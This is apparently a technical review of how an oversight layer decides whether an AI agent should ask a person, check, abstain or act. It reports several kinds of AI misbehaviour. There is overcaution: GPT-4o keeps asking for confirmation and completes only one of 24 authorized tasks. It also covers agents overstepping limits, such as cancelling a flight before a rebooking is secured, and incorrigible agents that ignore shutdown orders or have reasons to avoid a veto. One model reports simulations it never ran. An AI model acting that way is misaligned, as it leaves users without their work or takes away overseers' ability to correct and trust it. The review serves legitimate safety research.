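|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | −1.9 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | −1.3 |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | −0.8 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | −0.4 |

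Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further and saved time, but the difference in malicious approvals between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. Even the best interface didn't make the answers reliable enough to justify deleting `old_runs` at this p. An approval from the group that used it would justify the deletion only if p started below about 3.4 percent.

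The statement also creates a new risk, because a reviewer may trust it when it is false. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each claim to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people catch a wrong summary. In a separate test, the software that tracks where files came from recognized 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so some dangerous requests would reach the reviewer with no warning in the summary.

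### Choosing who answers

Evidence helps only if the reader can interpret it. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can observe what it does and have some control over it. They object that builders often add a pause button or an approval prompt without giving people the means to understand or observe the system.

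Their examples come from a laboratory that tests AI agents on biological data. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the team found the mistake only when it examined the agent's method.

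The right evidence can make such a check quick for an expert. In another task, the lead researcher looked at a graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so he could quickly see whether something had gone badly wrong. The same graph wouldn't help someone who didn't know how flies walk. Even the expert could miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the graph would still look plausible.

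More detail isn't always better. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend choosing evidence to suit the reader and the task, with detailed records for an expert on a high-stakes task and simpler summaries or alerts for a novice. Their advice is plausible, but it rests on fieldwork and interviews, so they can't estimate how many more mistakes people would catch by following it.

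Jonas is the person who knows whether he needs the files in `old_runs`. The researcher who asked for more disk space could read a perfect summary of the folder's contents and still not know this. If the layer asks her because she is at the keyboard, it gets a faster but less valuable answer.

### Asking less often

The more questions people get, the less attention they have for each one, even when it is well designed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. These answers are self-reported, and the testers' 13.6 percent suggests that some respondents overstate how careful they are.

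A similar change appears over months in reviews of finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were getting used to approving, but they did not measure code quality directly, and more approvals and fewer comments would have been reasonable if the agents had improved.

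If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking about more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires. In its opening example, a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day has a worse outcome than one that sends five. The paper doesn't test this on people, so a designer can't use it to work out how many questions a particular reviewer can handle.

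But showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan compared the participants who had to allow or deny all 18 actions with a second group, whose agent used a model to handle the routine ones. The second group saw only 10 prompts but approved 46.1 percent of the actions that went too far, compared with 40.3 percent in the first group.

Other participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions that went too far, they approved 66.8 percent of them. They saw about 11 prompts on average, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this and didn't randomly assign everyone in this group.

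The session had only 18 actions, too few to show much about fatigue over a working day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Designers of an oversight layer would need to know whether users read the remaining questions more carefully, but nobody has published a test of this.

### When to interrupt

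Researchers were studying the harm done by interruptions long before language-model agents existed. In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz proposed models in which a computer weighs the expected benefit of offering help against the disruption to someone who may not want it. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey later showed in experiments that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) argues that Horvitz's approach covers single decisions, whereas an agent's early mistake can ruin many later steps.

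A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake on 3 percent of them. Every step after a mistake is wasted until someone notices. A check takes the user 30 seconds and always finds the mistake, and the agent then redoes the affected steps correctly.

| When the user checks | Steps to redo, on average | Time spent redoing and checking |
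|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 10.6 | 243 s |
| After every 10 steps | 4.5 | 181 s |
| After every step | 0.9 | 918 s |

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model from watching eight people find and correct agents' errors, then tested it with 48 participants. Checking at the points the model chose reduced task completion time by 13.5 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. But the model minimizes time, so it doesn't account for actions that nobody can redo.

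The best time to ask also depends on what is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while an agent worked. They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself to a guess:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. An unclear goal can affect everything the agent does, while a missing data source may affect only a few steps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a benchmark for using online tools and another for repairing code.

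| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source or other input, online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source or other input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

When agents used online tools, learning the goal early almost doubled their success rate, but learning it halfway through hardly helped. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file and the agents assumed another format. By the time they got the answer, 90 percent of the way through, they had all finished in the wrong format.

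In the code repair results, even the latest answers were better than no answer, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none at all. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite its code, whereas the formula assumes that it can't undo earlier actions. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

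The agents' own timing was poor. In 300 further sessions on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are now old, but any agent that waits until it gets stuck could ask about the goal only after half the work is done.

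An oversight layer that reviews individual commands can wait until just before the deletion to ask about `old_runs` and still save the data, because the answer keeps its full value until the command runs and is worth nothing afterward. But that is late to find out what the researcher meant by "free up some space". If the agent had asked her at the start, it might never have proposed deleting Jonas's folder, and the layer wouldn't have had to interrupt him.

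## When should an agent stop instead of asking or acting?

If Jonas is on holiday and the backup server is offline, the layer has no good way to find out whether anyone needs `old_runs`. It can still abstain, which makes sense when acting is too risky and no probe or query is worthwhile. Unlike a block, abstaining ends the agent's whole attempt, so the layer first has to check what else the agent could try.

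### The cost of giving up

The usual model of abstention comes from pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits it to Chow, who published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's classifier has a *reject option*, which lets it decline to label a doubtful case. An error has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and declining has a fixed loss c. If the most likely label has probability m, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − m, so the classifier should decline whenever 1 − m is greater than c. In a two-label example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier picks a label only if its probability is above 80 percent.

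The decision about `old_runs` differs in two ways, because one mistake is far worse than the other and the layer may be able to check first. As before, deleting unneeded data is worth 1 and deleting needed data is worth −100. Let handing the task back be worth −0.2, since the researcher then has to read a note and find the space herself. If p is the probability that the data are needed, deletion is worth 1 − 101p, which beats −0.2 when p is below about 1.2 percent. With a check that costs 0.1, the layer can delete after a reassuring result and abstain after a worrying one. The best choice then depends on p and on the check:

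| Check available | Delete without checking | Check first | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p below 1.2% | | p above 1.2% |
| Right 95% of the time | p below 0.17% | 0.17% to 17% | p above 17% |
| Perfect | p below 0.1% | 0.1% to 92% | p above 92% |

Whether the layer should check or abstain depends on the quality of the available check as well as on how unsure the layer is. At p = 50 percent, it should run a perfect check but abstain if it has only the 95 percent one.

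The same comparison shows when a block is better than abstaining. Suppose another attempt carries a penalty of 0.1, and finding a safe solution, such as compressing the folder, would be worth 0.9. A safe solution is then worth 1.1 more than handing the task back, so the agent should continue if its chance of success is above about 9 percent. If the next attempt might itself do harm, the chance has to be higher.

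All these thresholds depend on the layer's probabilities being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### When another search isn't worth it

A layer that has looked and found nothing has still learned something. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent searching records for a missing fact. The fact is in the records with probability r, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

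q(k) = r × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − α)^k).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a copy of `old_runs` exists somewhere, and each search would find an existing copy half the time. The first four searches then have a 25, 17, 10 and 6 percent chance of success, each assuming the earlier ones failed. Finding a copy lets the layer delete the folder instead of abstaining, which raises the payoff by 1.2. If each search lowers the payoff by 0.1, a search is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 8.3 percent, so the layer should abstain after three failed searches. The one-step rule, which considers only the next search, works here because each search is less likely to succeed than the one before.

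*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when a language model should abandon a math problem, given that some attempts look hopeless and then recover. A small network estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the model stops writing once that chance falls below the value assigned to abstaining. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 normally got 16 percent right. When it abandoned 90 percent of the problems, it got 64 percent of the rest right, compared with 34 percent for simpler ways of choosing which to abandon. But waiting longer to decide can work better if low estimates often recover, a benefit that Davidov and colleagues call the option value of waiting.

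### Telling agents that they may quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested quitting on 12 models in 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The scenarios involve things like bank transfers, medical records and door locks. The user means no harm but leaves out something important, and the simulator is designed to create situations in which the agent will fail.

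Each model ran every scenario with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second only said that the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. However, it told the agent not to quit if it could first learn more through safe actions, so probes came before abstaining. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. These are some of the results for the first and third prompts:

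| Model | Quit rate, third prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.86 |
| Average of all 12 | 25% | 0.79 → 1.19 | 1.01 → 0.98 |

The second prompt, which gave the agent permission to quit, raised safety by only 0.17 on average, much less than the third, which also told it when to quit. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send all their Bitcoin to "the" address in a note that contains two. With the second prompt, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. With the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

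The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive than it looks because of how quitting was scored. Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of its tasks, yet its helpfulness hardly changed. An agent that correctly quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification got 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, about twice the average score without quitting. The scores therefore don't show how much work users would lose. Many of the "quits" were also actually questions, as in the Bitcoin example. Plaut, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that they didn't test a prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what made the agents safer.

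### Stopping too often and too seldom

A better test also includes tasks that the agent should finish. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have completed but held back on only 59.1 percent of the others. They were no more likely to refuse when the task would change something, such as deleting a file, than when it only called for a report. Newer models weren't reliably better at holding back. The Claude and Gemini families improved from one generation to the next, while GPT-5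 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

More information would not have prevented many of these failures to stop. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74 percent of the agents that failed to stop had already seen that reason in a tool's output.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares instructions with a separate checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs. The checkpoint looks for missing fields, checks the current state, and has a second model judge whether the user authorized the action. During the resulting pause, which the paper calls "informed abstention", the system asks the user, makes one limited check or hands the decision to a person. The first figure in each cell below is the share of 120 hazardous scenarios in which the system held back, and the second is the share of 24 authorized tasks that it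 carried out.

| Model | No instructions | Instructions only | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorized tasks and kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The quitting study could easily have missed this kind of failure, because every one of its scenarios had something wrong. The checkpoint did much better, but the researchers built its test scenarios around the three kinds of gap it checks for, and 24 authorized tasks are too few for precise rates.

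### Learning when mistakes are permanent

An agent could also learn from experience when to hold back, but ordinary trial and error fails if a mistake is irreversible. Plaut illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to a high reward forever, the other leads to a low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can find out only by trying one, and it can't recover if it chooses wrong.

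*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore adds a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. This lets the agent learn about a dangerous action without anyone trying it.

The payoff of an action is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The regret R is this probability for the mentor minus the same probability for the agent. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe 99 percent of the time and the agent 95 percent, the regret is 0.04. The total regret has to approach zero here, whereas standard learning theory only requires the average loss per step to shrink, which allows any number of disasters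 if T is large enough.

The agent also needs a way to tell when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed L.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. The agent has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked, and the small risks from its many wrong guesses add up. The mentor's behavior therefore has to follow a pattern simple enough to learn.

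Let there be two actions and a mentor who satisfies local generalization and whose policy belongs to a class the agent knows. Let the class either have finite Littlestone dimension d, or have finite VC dimension d with σ-smooth situations. Then for every T, their algorithm guarantees

- expected regret: E[R] = O((dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T)
- expected number of queries: E[Q] = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)).

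O(...) means "at most a constant times", and D is the largest distance between two situations the agent meets. The VC and Littlestone dimensions measure how complicated a class of policies is. Situations are σ-smooth if an adversary can influence which situations come up but can't concentrate them too heavily on a few. In the Littlestone case, σ has no effect. As T grows, the regret approaches zero, and so does the share of steps in which the agent asks, as long as D stays bounded.

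The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random now and then to keep learning. It also asks if it has no record of the mentor taking the proposed action in a similar enough situation. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be.

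The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps with n = 1 give a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 queries, while n = 10 gives a regret of about 0.52 and around 720,000 queries. Describing the state of a computer takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem doesn't certify any practical system, though it does support the general strategy of asking when a situation is unfamiliar.

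It also assumes that the mentor always answers and behaves safely, which fails if the reviewer approves nearly everything. Measuring how familiar a situation is to the agent is also difficult. Plaut describes tests in a video game where the researchers moved the coin that the agent was supposed to collect, and some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random.

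*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change what happens next. The guarantee is weaker because the agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero, but the total shortfall may not.

Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), remove the mentor and let the agent abstain for a guaranteed payoff of 0. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. Their algorithm starts with familiar situations, where it knows acting is beneficial, and explores outward only as far as the loss from a mistake would be tolerable. This works if payoffs change gradually and situations are independent draws from one distribution. They also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no safe way of learning exists, and the agent can't count on ever finding out where acting would help.

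### When nobody answers

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three ways for the software that runs an agent to handle a request that gets no reply. It can deny the request after a time limit, which keeps work moving but makes the decision for the user. It can wait indefinitely, which may stall the task, or it can wait and send one reminder. If the user stops the agent while a request is open, the paper recommends withdrawing the request and telling the model that nobody refused it. Otherwise the agent may wrongly conclude that the user objected.

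An agent shouldn't treat a missing reply as approval. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of agents, a question that times out stays unresolved and goes to the asking agent's supervisor. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) never approves high-risk actions automatically. It also tracks whether anyone is there to answer, so an agent working alone can stop instead of waiting forever.

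Waiting wastes less time if the agent has other work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the suspended action and lets the agent work on something else until someone replies. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work can do better by asking earlier, because the person can answer in the meantime. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But in their model the person always becomes available eventually, so the agent never has to give up.

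In practice that isn't certain, and each silent hour makes a reply less likely. The search formula also applies here. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Jonas is at work and, if he is, a 50 percent chance that he replies in any given hour. The chance of a reply in the next hour starts at 45 percent and drops to 11 percent after five silent hours and 6 percent after six. At p = 0.05, a reliable answer is worth 1.14 more than abstaining. If each hour of waiting lowers the payoff by 0.1, the layer should wait up to six hours and then stop.

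That plan is worth about 0.57, compared with −0.2 for ending the task immediately. A reversible step may be better than either. If the lab has a spare disk, the agent could move `old_runs` there and leave Jonas a note. We assume the move is worth 0.8 if he doesn't need the data. If he does, it is worth −1, because he has to find the folder and repair any scripts that use it. At p = 0.05, the move is worth 0.71. Without a spare disk, the layer should wait.

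### Stopping halfway

So far, we have assumed that abstaining does the same small amount of harm whenever the layer chooses it. That is true of `old_runs` until the deletion starts, but many tasks have a stage where stopping is worse than either finishing or never starting.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds that no suitable seat exists, and reports that it couldn't rebook, leaving the user with no flight. Seven of the 17 models canceled a flight in this way before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

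Abstaining after the cancellation leaves the user stranded, whereas before it they would have kept the original ticket. The agent should therefore keep looking for any acceptable seat or get help quickly. A layer that reviews one command at a time could easily allow the cancellation because the user asked for it. To prevent the harm, the layer has to look at the later steps too and hold the cancellation until it has confirmed that the new seat is available.

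Some tasks have no harmless moment to stop. ToolEmu's simulated tools include an emergency dispatch system, where an agent that quits in the middle of a call may leave someone without an ambulance. For such tasks, designers have to prepare a safe fallback, such as transferring the call to a human dispatcher on duty.

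## When does the case for asking break down?

An oversight layer can work out that a question is worth asking, but the agent it oversees may have no reason to accept the answer. If the agent expects a person's veto to make things worse, it has an incentive to avoid the veto.

### Why an agent might accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study this incentive. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person, who then allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person. Switching off is worth 0 to them, but the robot doesn't know how much the action is worth.

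Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. A person who always judges correctly allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. In general, if U is what the action is worth to the person, waiting for a perfect judge beats the robot's next best option by

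min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second is its advantage over acting. In the example they are 6 and 4, so the robot gains 4 by waiting. Neither term can be negative, for much the same reason that free information can't lower expected value.

But the person may make mistakes. If they err at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. Waiting is then better than acting only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the stakes are the same and the action is good with probability g, where g is at least one half, e must be below 1 − g. The robot should therefore wait if the person would be wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

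| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making robots more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because this makes them less useful.

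The limit also depends on which mistake is worse. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant called Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2 percent of her answers are wrong, Rob does better to book without asking, because a mistaken "no" gives up 45 on average, while an unwanted booking loses only 5.

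Asking still can't hurt if Rob is free to ignore the reply. But if 2 percent of Alice's answers are wrong, he would book the hotel even after she said no. Neth points out that an agent can value a person's answer as information without treating it as final. The agent can't do this under an oversight layer that holds the action until someone approves it.

Neth accepts that Rob may be right to overrule an unreliable answer if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. Now they have to give Rob good probabilities about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

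Neth also describes agents that would turn down free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and an agent that doubts it will update correctly may prefer not to learn at all. It is unclear how far this applies to current language models, which don't obviously follow any such decision rule.

Letting an agent use probes to look things up saves people time, but it can also weaken the agent's reason to accept a veto. In the off-switch game, the person is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might prefer to learn from that and then decide for itself.

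### An agent that is confidently wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty doesn't help if the agent is uncertain about the wrong thing. In its example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. A correctly programmed agent knows this and learns from the person's instructions. But in 10 percent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent believes the action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe alternative.

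The faulty agent still doesn't know which of its two values is correct, but both are higher than 1, so no answer could change its choice and it calculates that asking has no value. It does the harmful thing in 5 percent of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average outcome. The other 95 percent can contribute at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever they say. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the agent's faulty values also lead it to ignore the order.

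Carey proposes a small module, simple enough to verify, that carries out a shutdown instruction even if the rest of the system is wrong. In his example, this raises the best achievable average to 0.9. The module still has to cover every route to the harmful action, and the agent must have no incentive to avoid the module. Carey tried to create the right incentive by rewarding shutdown, but a large reward made even the working agent shut down, and a reward meant to leave the agent indifferent failed if avoiding the module brought even a small benefit.

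An oversight layer that holds actions before they take effect does a similar job. But a layer built on a language model is neither small nor verified, and it may make the same mistake as the agent. *LEANGUARD*'s formally checked rules come closer to what Carey had in mind, though they cover far fewer situations.

### When the agent and the person know different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an agent has some code that would delete files the user no longer wants. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, but only the agent knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

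| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which type of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the user agrees. Always asking is worth 1 overall.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user can then infer that any code the agent asks about is modern, so they will refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1.75, although the agent sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed user would have refused. Always deferring is therefore not the best plan, even though both sides want the same outcome and the user makes no mistakes.

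The agent can fix this by saying which type of code it has. The user can then refuse both bad combinations, which raises the value to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But sharing only some of the information can lead the agent to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the version number's first digit, the best plan is worth 1 and the agent always asks. If the user sees the full number, the best plan is worth 1.33, but the agent runs one type of code without asking.

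These examples prove that such cases exist but don't show that they are common. They are another reason for an oversight layer to include the agent's relevant knowledge in a query. But they don't justify letting an agent act alone whenever it claims to know more than the user, because an agent with bad values could make the same claim.

### How good are the probabilities?

A layer with the right goal can still make bad decisions if its probabilities are wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were 88 percent confident on average, but only 79 percent of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones.

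Overconfidence is worse when agents judge their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent built on the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
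| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98 percent confidence in nearly all its answers but was right about 82 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the simpler version of the test. Size also matters, which is a concern for oversight layers that use small models to save time. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Developers rarely publish calibration figures that would help a designer choose a model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed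 reports on major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any of them.

These tests measured confidence in an answer or a solution, not the probability that an action would do harm, so a layer's errors could be larger or smaller. Even an error of a few percentage points can make a layer skip a useful check. Suppose a layer estimates a 0.05 percent chance that someone needs the data in `old_runs`, but the true chance is 5 percent. With the values used earlier, it calculates that a perfect check is worth 0.05, less than the 0.1 deducted for checking, and deletes the folder. At the true probability, deleting is worth −4.05 on average, while checking first is worth 0.85.

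A designer can correct a model's overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with what happened. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and reduced the average gap between estimates and outcomes from 42 percentage points to 1. But the correction doesn't help the model distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the model gave the correct one the higher estimate only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The correction also needs many past cases with known outcomes, which are hard to collect for rare disasters.

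### Do the probabilities change consistently?

To calculate the value of a question, a layer has to predict how each answer would change its belief. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models do this. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave the models every probability needed for an exact calculation. After six experiments, the probability that models answering without reasoning gave to the correct class was over 30 percentage points lower than that given by a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments.

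Recent models came close to the exact answer when they used reasoning. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it hadn't run. It matched the program when it could run code. These results are encouraging, but a real oversight layer doesn't receive a complete list of probabilities.

The models were much less consistent across separate chats, where almost every model contradicted itself in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule of probability that Filbry and colleagues tested. Within one chat, Gemini contradicted itself in 10 percent of scenarios. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports similar problems in stock return forecasts from 15 models. In one particularly inconsistent case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40 and 38 percent but put the combined range at 82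 percent instead of 78. Adding irrelevant details to a prompt could make the inconsistency ten times larger.

Such errors can make a useless question look valuable. In the earlier example, Jonas and Petra were equally likely to have created `old_runs`, and asking which of them did was worthless because the chance that the data are needed is 5 percent either way. But a language model that considers the two answers in separate calls might return 5 percent for Jonas and 0.5 percent for Petra. The layer would then calculate that the question is worth about 0.25, because it could safely delete the folder if the answer were "Petra". If it asks and acts on the answer, it loses about 2 on average, because half the time the answer is "Petra" and it deletes a folder that still has a 5 percent chance of being needed.

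The two estimates average 2.75 percent, not the 5 percent the layer started with, which reveals the mistake. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related test, based on the principle that the starting belief alone should not predict the direction of a rational update. A layer could run a check like this before it relies on a calculated value, or it could have the model state how likely each answer is in each case and have code do the arithmetic.

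### Possibilities missing from the list

Even perfect arithmetic covers only the possibilities on the layer's list. Any possibility missing from the list has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. A question that matters only if a missing possibility is true therefore seems worthless.

Suppose the layer's list of possibilities for `old_runs` is that the backup server has a full copy, a partial copy or no copy. In fact, the server keeps a live mirror, which deletes whatever the researcher's machine deletes. The layer compares every file, finds a perfect match and becomes almost certain that the deletion is safe. Comparing the files again would only make it more confident. It should have asked whether the server keeps files after someone deletes the originals, but it gives that question no value because any copy on the server survives in every case on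 its list.

A test of the agent's predictions can miss this kind of error too. Carey considers a safeguard in which the agent follows a person's instructions for a while and gets to act alone only if it predicts them accurately. If it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will look perfect, but it may choose the bad one every time once it acts alone.

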